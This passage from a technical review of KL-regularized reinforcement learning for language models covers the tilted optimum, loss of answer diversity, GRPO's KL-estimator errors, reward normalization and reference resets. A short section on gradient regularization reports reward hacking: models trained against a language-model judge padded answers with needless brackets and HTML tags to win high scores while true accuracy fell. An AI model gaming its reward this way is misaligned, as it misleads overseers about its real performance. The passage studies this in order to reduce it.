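The last column gives −ln p, the ceiling described earlier, which D(μ, p) reaches when the policy is always right. Any divergence above that ceiling must come from changes in the relative proportions of different correct answers or of different incorrect ones.

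Suppose training raises the success rate on a prompt from 20% to 95%, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference ends at 10 nats. The higher success rate accounts for only 1.3 nats. The other 8.7 come from shifting probability among correct answers and among incorrect ones, which doesn't increase the expected reward.

Applying this test to a whole training run requires averaging −ln p over the prompts. Using the average success rate instead would make the ceiling too low, because rarely solved prompts have much higher ceilings. If none of the available samples from the reference solves a prompt, that prompt's ceiling is unknown.

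### Three sources of entropy

We can split entropy in the same way. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use this decomposition:

H(π) = h(μ) + μ · H(π⁺) + (1 − μ) · H(π⁻)

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right, which is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The others are the spread among correct answers, H(π⁺), and among incorrect ones, H(π⁻), each weighted by how often the policy gives that kind of answer. Only a change in H(π⁺) or H(π⁻) conflicts with the formula.

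Total entropy can fall substantially without any such change. Suppose correct answers have an entropy of 20 nats and incorrect ones 60. Raising the success rate from 20% to 95% then lowers total entropy from 52.5 to 22.2 nats, although the model's correct answers are as varied as before. In real models, Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of incorrect answers was usually several times that of correct ones, and that both were far above 0.69 nats.

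This complicates the best-known result on entropy in reasoning training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training while performance rose. They fitted the relation

R = −a · exp(H) + b

where R is performance, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are fitted constants. They concluded that models trade entropy for performance, which reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy runs out.

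When H is small, this curve is close to a straight line. The entropy split also gives a nearly straight line between total entropy and μ if the spread within each group stays fixed. A steady fall in entropy as performance rises therefore doesn't show that correct answers became less varied.

Under the formula, a model that is always right still has the entropy of the reference's correct answers, whereas the fitted curve continues to zero entropy. A model whose entropy is close to zero has lost variety among its correct answers. Comparing the formula with the curve also requires accounting for length, because a response's total entropy depends on its number of tokens as well as the entropy of each.

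### When β is zero

The fitted relation comes from runs that used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several other projects that dropped the KL penalty and reported better performance.

With β = 0, the objective is just the average reward, and every policy that is always right maximizes it. One such policy is Dymetman's filtered reference, which keeps all the correct answers in their original proportions. Another gives the same correct answer every time. Because both are optimal, a loss of variety in these runs can't contradict the formula.

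The final policy then depends on the training process, including its random noise. Huang and colleagues show this with an extreme case in which every response earns a reward of 1. If the update doesn't subtract the average reward, each step raises the probability of whatever the model happened to sample. The expected change in the parameters is zero, but entropy can still fall.

Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, and a noisy update moves the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal chance. The average split is still 50:50, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible updates. This condition does not necessarily hold everywhere in a real network.

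They observed this decline in entropy when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on grade-school mathematics. The theory predicts the same decline when every response earns −1, although penalizing common responses usually raises entropy. In that experiment, occasional large drops outweighed more frequent increases. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, reduces the noise, and it slowed the loss of entropy in their other runs.

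### The spread among correct answers

To test the formula's prediction about variety, we need runs with a positive β and a measure of variety among correct answers alone. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tracked the entropies of correct and incorrect responses separately. They varied the strength of the ordinary KL penalty and compared it with their own penalty, conditional KL (CKL), which is KL(π⁺ || ρ⁺).

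Like the closely related CoKL, CKL penalizes only changes in the proportions among correct answers. The best policy under CKL always answers correctly and keeps those proportions, however strong the penalty is.

To estimate the CKL gradient, Huang and colleagues compute log[π(y)/ρ(y)] for each correct response in a group and subtract the average over those responses. This removes the part of the log-ratio that comes from the model being right more often. The penalty is zero when a group has fewer than two correct responses, because there is nothing to compare. They sampled only four responses per prompt, so the penalty was usually zero for prompts that the model rarely solved.

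Strong ordinary KL penalties severely limited the increase in reward, while CKL allowed a higher reward and still preserved the entropy of correct answers. In runs of 20 passes through the data, CKL with a coefficient of 1 preserved the original distribution of correct answers about as well as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, but was consistently more accurate.

The formula predicts no such trade-off between accuracy and variety. Any positive β should preserve the proportions among correct answers, and a coefficient of 0.3 should barely limit accuracy on most prompts. If the 20-pass runs doubled the rewards, as the listed shorter runs did, that coefficient corresponds to β = 0.15 on a 0-to-1 reward scale. Without further rescaling, the optimal policy would be right over 99% of the time on a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time, and 89% of the time on a prompt that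 the reference model solves 1% of the time.

The severe limits suggest that training with an ordinary penalty stopped before reaching its optimum. This inference is tentative because GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which changes the effective β. Huang and colleagues list only one random seed for these experiments, and their measure counts two wordings of the same solution as different answers.

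### Counting distinct solutions

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid the wording problem by using tasks where a program can tell which solution a response contains. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem: colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing short Python functions that return factors, solving equations step by step, and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits. Two programs that return the same factors count as one solution, as do two colourings that differ only in spacing.

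Pairwise diversity is the probability that two correct responses to a prompt contain different solutions. It is zero if every correct response gives the same solution, and 0.5 if there are two equally common solutions. Since it depends only on the proportions of solutions among correct responses, the reward-tilting formula predicts that training leaves it unchanged on training prompts at every positive β.

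They first trained models without a reference penalty, mostly with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in a group. For Qwen2.5-3B, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training methods and five tasks. The model solved 73 of the 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO.

Because β was zero, the objective allowed training to move away from the reference's proportions, and these losses show only that it did. But the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, also stayed far from the maximum average reward. It solved 44% of problems at least once in eight attempts, and its diversity was 0.004, averaged over the five tasks. Training it 50% longer or sampling 50% more responses per prompt barely changed its accuracy.

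The researchers then added a method that stores one example of each correct solution found so far and regularly trains on the stored examples with equal weight. This raised accuracy over eight attempts to 75% and diversity to 0.37. The same network can be both more accurate and more varied, so the Dr. GRPO result isn't due to the network's size or to a necessary trade-off between accuracy and diversity. The extra variety isn't evidence for the tilted optimum, though, because equal weighting pulls the model towards using every stored solution equally rather than in the reference's proportions.

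### Reference penalties from 0.001 to 0.3

d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO and a KL penalty towards the initial model, with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Each run had the same number of updates and sampled responses. According to the formula, a larger β should lower the success rate while diversity stays where it started. In the experiment, averaged over the three tasks with enough correct answers to measure initial diversity, a larger β lowered accuracy and preserved more diversity.

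On the ingredient task, diversity started at about 0.91. With a penalty of β = 0.3, it ended at 0.93, close to the predicted value, and the model solved 83% of problems at least once in eight attempts. Without a penalty, diversity ended at 0.00. If training reached the optimum for every positive β, diversity would also stay near 0.91 at β = 0.001 and could drop only at β = 0.

A weak KL penalty may fail to preserve variety because it penalizes the loss so little. Suppose a policy is always right but gives only one answer, which makes up 1% of the reference's correct answers. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than that of a policy that is always right and keeps all the correct answers. At β = 0.3, this difference adds 1.4 units of reward to the penalty, more than the reward for being right. At β = 0.001, it adds only 0.0046.

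A strong penalty worked less well on the other tasks. On the equation task with β = 0.3, diversity was 0.10 and the model solved 21% of problems in eight attempts, compared with 82% for the stored-example method. On graph colouring, none of the tested penalties matched that method's combination of accuracy and diversity.

The measurements come from held-out prompts, where the formula makes no prediction, but they are still suggestive because the same generators produced the held-out and training problems. GX-Chen and colleagues' random-integer runs are clearer evidence, because most of them collapsed at positive values of β on the prompt used in training.

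ModeBench also includes results for seven commercially hosted models, which were similarly narrow. Their average diversity corresponded to between 1.17 and 1.47 equally common solutions per problem. On the hardest graph-colouring problems used in this comparison, all 1,024 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem gave the same colouring. Without knowing the reference model, reward and β, we can't tell from these figures whether the models match a tilted optimum, or even whether reinforcement learning caused the narrowness.

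### Solving a problem at least once

Many studies measure diversity by pass@k. For k independent attempts at one prompt, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − μ)^k

Pass@k depends only on the success rate, so a model that gives the same correct answer every time has a pass@k of 1. Since the optimum's success rate is never below the reference's, the formula predicts that pass@k never falls on any training prompt, for any k. The expected number of distinct correct solutions in k attempts can't fall either.

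Average pass@k over many prompts can still fall while average single-attempt accuracy rises, but only if the success rate falls on at least one prompt. Suppose training raises one prompt's success rate from 50% to 95% and lowers another's from 2% to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%. At large k, average pass@k mostly reflects how many prompts the model can answer correctly at all.

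*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when given few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models solved more problems when given many (large k). Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing solutions more likely without extending the range of problems the models could solve.

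The comparison used benchmark problems outside the training set. The same result on training prompts would contradict the formula, because it would mean that some success rates had fallen. On test problems, it shows only that the changes generalized unevenly. Checking only final answers also favours varied guesses when k is large. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

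Later results are mixed. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave models 32 attempts at problems from six standard mathematics benchmarks.

| Percent solved in 32 attempts | Base model | Dr. GRPO | Dr. GRPO with stored examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| AMC23 | 87.5 | 76.7 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.8 | 54.6 | 62.0 |
| Minerva | 47.4 | 49.1 | 54.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
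| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 21.7 |

Dr. GRPO clearly scored below the base model on AMC23 and OlympiadBench. The AIME differences mean little, because each test has 30 problems and one problem is worth 3.3 points. Training on stored examples recovered most of the drop on AMC23 and OlympiadBench, so rewarding correct answers doesn't have to cause it.

How the objective weights prompts may also matter. MaxRL maximizes the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the average success rate, which gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves. In a single run without stored examples, it solved 85% of AMC23, compared with 76.7% for Dr. GRPO.

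The results also depend on how similar the test problems are to the training problems. Huang and colleagues found that models trained for 20 passes without a penalty were more accurate on datasets similar to the training set but collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems.

Mittal and colleagues report a more favourable result. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a more recent open model, on mathematics problems with β = 0. On recent competition problems, the trained model had a higher pass@k than the starting model at the values of k they tested. But the starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so this result doesn't show that the trained model would beat a purely pretrained one at large k.

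### Does training only sharpen the base model?

In the debate over these results, "sharpening" can mean two operations. The first raises the reference's probabilities to a power α above 1 and rescales them, which favours whatever the model already tends to write, right or wrong. The second, the tilt, favours correct answers without changing their odds relative to one another. If the reference gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the first operation with α = 2 raises the wrong answer's share to 69%, while the tilt always raises the right answer's share.

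Mittal and colleagues compared the two with the same reinforcement learning code. Their general target is

ρ(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

Leaving out the reward gives pure sharpening, and α = 1 gives the usual tilted optimum. They also trained models to maximize only the reference's log-probability, which is the limit of extreme sharpening, and compared them with models trained only on correctness.

Maximizing log-probability raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.3% before training to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but accuracy fell to 19.6% by the end of training. Training on correctness reached 66.9% and remained stable.

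The quantity being maximized kept rising during the collapse, so optimization hadn't failed. Each extra token lowers a response's log-probability, so the model learned to write very short responses. When Mittal and colleagues trained on responses of fixed length instead, final accuracy was 60.0%.

Sharpening at sampling time can do better than this training because the training searches less thoroughly for the most probable text. Beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses and extends them, reached 69.2% with the untrained Qwen model, slightly above the model trained on correctness. But on the harder competition problems, beam search with the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correctness still helped.

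When Mittal and colleagues combined sharpening with a correctness reward, accuracy generally improved as β fell, which gave the reward more influence. The formula predicts this direction for success rates, although these were test problems. Mild sharpening (α = 1.25) sometimes raised accuracy slightly on the hard problems. So sharpening alone doesn't explain the gains from correctness rewards, but the experiments didn't measure whether the odds between correct answers stayed the same as in the reference.

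Even the exact tilted optimum can only reweight answers the reference can already produce, but the change can be large. If the reference answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the optimum makes each correct answer up to 1/p times as likely as it was under the reference. For a prompt that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts, that is an increase of up to 1,000 times.

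## Do PPO and GRPO optimize the objective as written?

PPO in its usual form optimizes the objective as written, at least on freshly sampled responses, but GRPO in its published form doesn't. Both algorithms sample responses, estimate which ones did better than expected, and make those more likely. They differ in where they apply the KL penalty and how they scale the reward, and these differences change the policy that training moves toward. A trained model can therefore miss the tilted optimum because its training code optimized a different objective.

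### PPO step by step

In each cycle, PPO samples a batch of responses from the current policy and records their probabilities, which define the "old" policy for that batch. It scores each response and subtracts a penalty of β·log(π/ρ) at each token, where π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference give that token. A second network, the critic, predicts the remaining reward after each partial response. A token's advantage A is roughly how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted.

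PPO then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. Let w be the current policy's probability for a token divided by the old policy's. PPO maximizes the average of

min{ w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A }

where clip keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good token's probability has risen by 20%, raising it further earns nothing more from this batch. The next batch starts from the new policy, though, and growth of 20% per batch compounds to a factor of about 80 million after 100 batches. Clipping slows the policy down but doesn't keep it near the reference.

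To check whether PPO follows the objective J, we can differentiate J with respect to the policy's parameters:

∇J = Σ π(y) { r(y) − β log[π(y)/ρ(y)] } ∇log π(y) − β Σ π(y) ∇log π(y)

The last sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward r − β·log(π/ρ), treated as a fixed number for each response, which is the reward PPO uses. With fresh samples and an accurate critic, PPO's first step on each batch therefore follows the gradient of J on average. Later steps on the same batch follow it less exactly. But once training settles, the old and new policies coincide and the clip has no effect, so PPO's target is still the tilted optimum. PPO may not reach that optimum. In Zhao and colleagues' infilling task, it ended 19 nats away.

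### GRPO step by step

GRPO does without the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses and compares them with each other:

A(i) = [r(i) − mean of the group's rewards] / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one response out of four is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and gives each wrong one −0.58. If three are correct, they get 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. GRPO applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens and uses PPO's clipped formula.

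GRPO also moves the penalty from the reward to the objective, where it subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. The software then differentiates the whole expression, including the estimate. The gradient of the estimate is wrong on average, even though the estimate itself is correct on average.

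### Three estimates of the same divergence

Programmers commonly use three estimates of KL(π || ρ), known as k1, k2 and k3 after a 2020 note by John Schulman. Each is computed from one response sampled from the policy.

| | Formula | Average over fresh samples | Average gradient when used as a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | log(π/ρ) | KL(π ‖ ρ) | zero |
| k2 | ½ [log(π/ρ)]² | close to KL(π ‖ ρ) if π is near ρ | gradient of KL(π ‖ ρ) |
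| k3 | ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ) | KL(π ‖ ρ) | gradient of KL(ρ ‖ π) |

k3 is attractive because it is usually less noisy than k1 and never negative. For a response with probability 0.1 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference, k1 is −0.69 and k3 is 0.31.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out the last column. Changing the parameters affects the divergence by changing each response's log-ratio and how often each response appears. Differentiating an estimate on samples already drawn captures only the change in the estimate's value on those samples and misses the change in how often they appear.

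The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero, so a k1 loss adds noise but doesn't pull the policy towards the reference, however large β is. The gradient of k2 is log(π/ρ)·∇log π, which averages to the gradient of the objective's KL term, even though k2 itself is a biased estimate of the divergence.

For k3, the average gradient is −Σ ρ(y)·∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the forward divergence KL(ρ || π). (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".) This average gradient comes entirely from the term ρ/π − 1, which averages to zero and is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 5 would leave the average value of k3 unchanged but make its average gradient five times as large.

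### The optimum under k3

On fresh samples, a k3 loss on whole responses therefore maximizes average reward minus β·KL(ρ || π). To find the best policy, we add the condition that probabilities sum to 1, with a multiplier λ, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) + β·ρ(y)/π(y) = λ

π(y) = β·ρ(y) / (λ − r(y))

This is the forward-penalty optimum, which GX-Chen and colleagues study as a deliberate choice and GRPO reaches by accident. The reward no longer appears in an exponential. Multiplying out and summing over responses gives λ = β + the new policy's average reward, so a response gains probability only if its reward is above that average.

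In the four-answer example at β = 1, λ is 2.135 and answers A to D get probabilities of about 0.23, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.37, compared with 0.24, 0.39, 0.19 and 0.18 under the tilted optimum. The best answer, D, gets about twice its intended probability. B falls below its reference probability of 0.30, although its reward of 1 is well above the reference's average of 0.55. This policy is 0.11 nats from the tilted optimum, compared with 0.19 nats for the untrained reference.

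The forward penalty weights each response by its reference probability, so it heavily penalizes abandoning common responses but barely penalizes promoting rare ones. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.5. Raising the success rate to 50% gains 0.5 units of reward. The intended penalty for this change is 1.4, which exceeds the gain, while the forward penalty is 0.34.

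Tang and Munos trained a small policy with a separate parameter for each output, starting from the reference. With the correct gradient, the policy moved towards the tilted optimum and stopped closer to it when they used more samples per step. With k1 or k3 as a loss, the policy got no closer to it. The k3 policy instead approached β·ρ/(λ − r), the optimum of a different objective.

Equally rewarded responses also keep the same odds relative to each other at this optimum as under the reference model, so using k3 on whole responses doesn't explain why models lose variety among correct answers.

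### Penalizing one token at a time

GRPO computes k3 for each token and sums the results. These per-token losses leave out how the choice of a token affects later tokens and their penalties. Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole responses.

This can change the odds between correct answers, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference starts with token a or token b equally often, and its response is always correct after a but only half the time after b. The reference then gives the two correct responses odds of 2:1, which the tilted optimum preserves. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and the k3 penalty applies to each token with β = 0.1, exact training settles at about 1.7:1 instead. The error makes the correct answers more evenly likely here, so it doesn't explain the collapse seen in earlier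 experiments either.

GRPO's published loss also averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses. A token in a 100-token response therefore gets ten times as much weight as one in a 1,000-token response. J doesn't include this weighting.

### Training with different estimates

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the KL estimators k1 and k3, placing each in either the reward or the loss. They first used a toy model of binary sequences whose exact gradient they could compute. Only k1 in the reward gave the correct gradient on average, and k3 in the reward had the largest error.

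They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They used fresh samples for every update and a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The result is therefore not complicated by reused samples or by division by the standard deviation.

| Estimate and placement | Average gradient | Training |
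| --- | --- | --- |
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | no penalty, only noise | unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | forward KL at each token | stable |

Both stable versions learned more with a smaller β, but using k1 in the reward produced better models than using k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative lead on mathematics tests was 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. On college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training, the lead was 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

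Adding the same KL estimate to both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, because each placement supplies the part that the other omits. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen at β = 0.1, and both k1 and k3 outperformed k3 in the loss alone. This is good evidence that the runs with k3 in the loss alone did worse because of the wrong gradient, not some other property of k3.

Higher test accuracy doesn't show that these models reached the tilted optimum, and Shah and colleagues didn't measure how far from it the models were. They found that models trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, while k1 in the reward led to lower entropy. One would expect the lower forward KL if k3 penalizes forward KL. Shah and colleagues caution that neither measurement explains the difference in accuracy.

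### Reusing old samples

So far, the samples have come from the current policy. But GRPO, like PPO, often takes several steps on one batch, and after the first step the samples come from an outdated policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the k3 term then needs an importance weight, the same ratio w that multiplies the advantage, and that GRPO leaves it out.

Restoring the weight w also fixes the error on fresh samples. Although w equals 1 on a fresh sample, its gradient is ∇log π, so differentiating w·k3 brings back the missing effect of changing how often each token appears. The whole-response objective requires the ratio for the whole response, which is a product of many token ratios, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product is very noisy for long texts.

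Zhang and colleagues combined corrected gradients with a new form of clipping and a reference they updated periodically. Their method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO, a strong GRPO-style system, on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The full method changes several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the corrected penalty.

Large training systems often generate responses on some machines while others update the policy, so the samples can be many updates old. Shah and colleagues tested delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game. None of the four placements gives a correct gradient in this setting. But k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept training stable at β = 0.005, while runs without a penalty became unstable. A penalty can therefore stabilize training even when it doesn't lead to the distribution in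 the formula.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

GRPO's other change is to divide rewards by their standard deviation σ. The KL penalty is outside the reward, so it is not rescaled. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for large groups this is equivalent to replacing β with β·σ. Some PPO code also standardizes advantages, but these already include the penalty, so the division leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged.

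When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is √[μ(1 − μ)], where μ is the policy's current success rate. The effective penalty is half of β at μ = 50% and about a tenth of β at 1% or 99%, so it is weakest when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

With groups of two, this version of GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10. The size of the gap has no effect, even though the odds formula depends on it.

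The table applies the formulas for whole responses at β = 0.5, with large groups in the last column.

| Reference's success rate | Tilted optimum | k3 in the loss | k3 in the loss, normalized rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 65% | 65% | 87% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% | 80% |

The three targets differ greatly on hard problems, but at β = 0.1 they all exceed 90% accuracy on these prompts, so a measure as coarse as accuracy can't reliably show which one a run is following. In the four-answer example at β = 1, combining normalization with k3 gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.18, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.50.

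Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, isolates the effect of normalization by assuming an exact reverse-KL penalty. Each round of training then has a tilted optimum, but its tilt depends on the previous round's success rate p. The next success rate is

p(new) = 1 / { 1 + [(1 − p₀)/p₀] · exp(−1/(β√[p(1 − p) + δ])) }

where p₀ is the reference's success rate and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that any success rate at which this process settles is higher than p₀.

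There can be more than one such rate. For p₀ = 20% and β = 1, repeated rounds settle at 68%, compared with 40% for the tilted optimum of the original objective. But if the policy gets above about 94% on this prompt, σ becomes so small that further rounds take it to almost 100%. The end point then depends on the path as well as on the reference, the reward and β.

Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics at β = 0.1. Average success on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some problems, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those the reference never solved. The average distance from the predicted rates shrank and then levelled off. All the formulas above predict over 90% success at this β wherever the reference has a reasonable chance of solving the problem, so the run probably stopped well short of any of these targets.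 The comparison is imprecise, however, because the test problems weren't in the training set and training sampled at temperature 0.1 instead of 1.

Normalization changes how often the policy answers correctly. Under an exact KL penalty, it does not change the relative proportions of the correct answers, because every correct answer to a prompt gets the same advantage.

Vojnovic and Yun identify two changes that restore the exponential tilt: applying the importance weight to the penalty, and subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation σ. The tilt is still weaker than β implies, because the group's mean includes the response being scored, which multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 1/G for groups of G responses. With groups of four, the target is the tilted optimum for a penalty of 1.33β.

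### Stopping before the penalty matters

Even a correct penalty has little influence early in training. When the policy equals the reference, log(π/ρ) is zero for every response, and so is the penalty's gradient. The gradient grows only as the policy moves away from the reference. With a small β, a run can end before the penalty has much effect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping when they trained against learned rewards. The two are identical in the simple case where each step multiplies every response's probability by exp(η·A), with a small step size η, and rescales. After n steps with no penalty, the policy is proportional to ρ·exp(nη·r), which is exactly the tilted optimum for β = 1/(nη), so stopping sooner is equivalent to choosing a larger β. PPO and GRPO take ordinary gradient steps on a network's parameters, so for them the equivalence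 is at best approximate.

Newer results suggest that stopping early isn't always enough. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm instructions with a learned reward. They trained with and without a KL penalty, and stopped every run according to its win rate during training. The penalty raised the final win rate against reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for 3 billion. However, they searched for the best β at each size, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well.

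Whether the penalty helps also depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on grade-school math, using either a rule-based check or a small language model judge for the reward, and measured true accuracy.

| | Rule-based reward, 0.5B | Rule-based reward, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
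| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With rule-based rewards, the penalty lowered accuracy for the smaller model and made almost no difference for the larger one. When a judge scored the outputs, policies trained without the penalty learned to get high scores by adding unnecessary brackets and HTML tags. In the run Ackermann and colleagues plot, true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Stopping near the peak would have preserved some of that accuracy, but knowing when to stop requires measuring true accuracy during training.

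A small divergence from the reference doesn't show that the KL penalty is working. Shenfeld and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on its own samples tends to keep it near the reference even without a penalty. This makes sense for right-or-wrong rewards, because a model can stop giving wrong answers with little divergence unless the reference is rarely right. Repeating the run with a different β is a more informative test. If the final divergence hardly changes, something else is limiting it, such as the learning rate, the number of steps or the use of the policy's own samples for training.

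### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. These resets compound the tilt, so k fully optimized rounds with penalty β should be equivalent to one round with penalty β/k.

Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and a second, trained on the first one's preferences, supplied the reward. This let them measure the "true" reward throughout. The table gives the share of summaries that the large reward model preferred to reference summaries.

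| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets did much better in three of the four cases. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of β values with a fixed reference, and none matched the resets. If both methods had reached their optima, some fixed β would have produced the same policy as the resets, and so the same score, which suggests that at least one method did not reach its optimum.

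A k3 loss could break the equivalence in theory, because two rounds of β·ρ/(λ − r) don't generally equal one round with half the β. But the difference can be small. In the four-answer example, two rounds at β = 1 and one round at β = 0.5 both give D a probability of 0.66, and the other answers' probabilities differ only slightly.

Ackermann and colleagues think resets lead training to flatter regions, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and levelled off. Then the gradient shrank, and the reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell. This fits their explanation, but resets also require many more gradient steps, which could account for part of the gain. On AlpacaFarm, however, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest model and worse for the other two.

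### What published recipes do

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when training with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent open models trained without it, and cite Kimi as one that kept it for stability. Shah and colleagues report that DAPO's developers argued for dropping the penalty to let the model explore further and to reduce the memory needed for training. Prime-RL, a training library, appears to have removed its KL loss.

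When a run keeps the KL penalty, the algorithm's name doesn't identify the target policy. TRL, a widely used library, had a default β of 0.04 for GRPO when Vojnovic and Yun examined it in early 2025. Shah and colleagues list settings in three other libraries (VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL) that put k1 in the reward, so two runs with the same β and reference can have different target policies. Comparing a trained model with the tilted optimum also requires knowing which KL estimate the code used, where it put the penalty, whether it normalized the reward and whether it ever reset the reference.

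## Does DPO reach the same optimum?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses that people have already compared. It uses no separate reward model, and its standard form doesn't sample from the policy during training. If the data meet several conditions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is exactly the tilted optimum. Otherwise, the loss may have no minimum, or it may be equally low for policies that behave very differently.

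### Turning the optimum into a loss

Take the logarithm of the tilted optimum q and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log[q(y)/ρ(y)] + β · log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses:

r(a) − r(b) = β · { log[q(a)/ρ(a)] − log[q(b)/ρ(b)] }

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers a to b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). *Direct Preference Optimization* replaces q in this expression with the policy being trained and makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. Write w for the preferred response in a pair, l for the rejected one, and

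g = log[π(w)/ρ(w)] − log[π(l)/ρ(l)]

The gap g is how far, in nats, training has moved the log-odds between the two responses in favour of w. The loss for the pair is −log σ(βg), which starts at log 2, or 0.693, because the policy starts as the reference and g is zero. Each gradient step pushes log π(w) up and log π(l) down with a weight of β·σ(−βg), so pairs that already have a large gap have less influence.

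If a fraction p of people prefer w, the average loss for the pair is

−p · log σ(βg) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βg)

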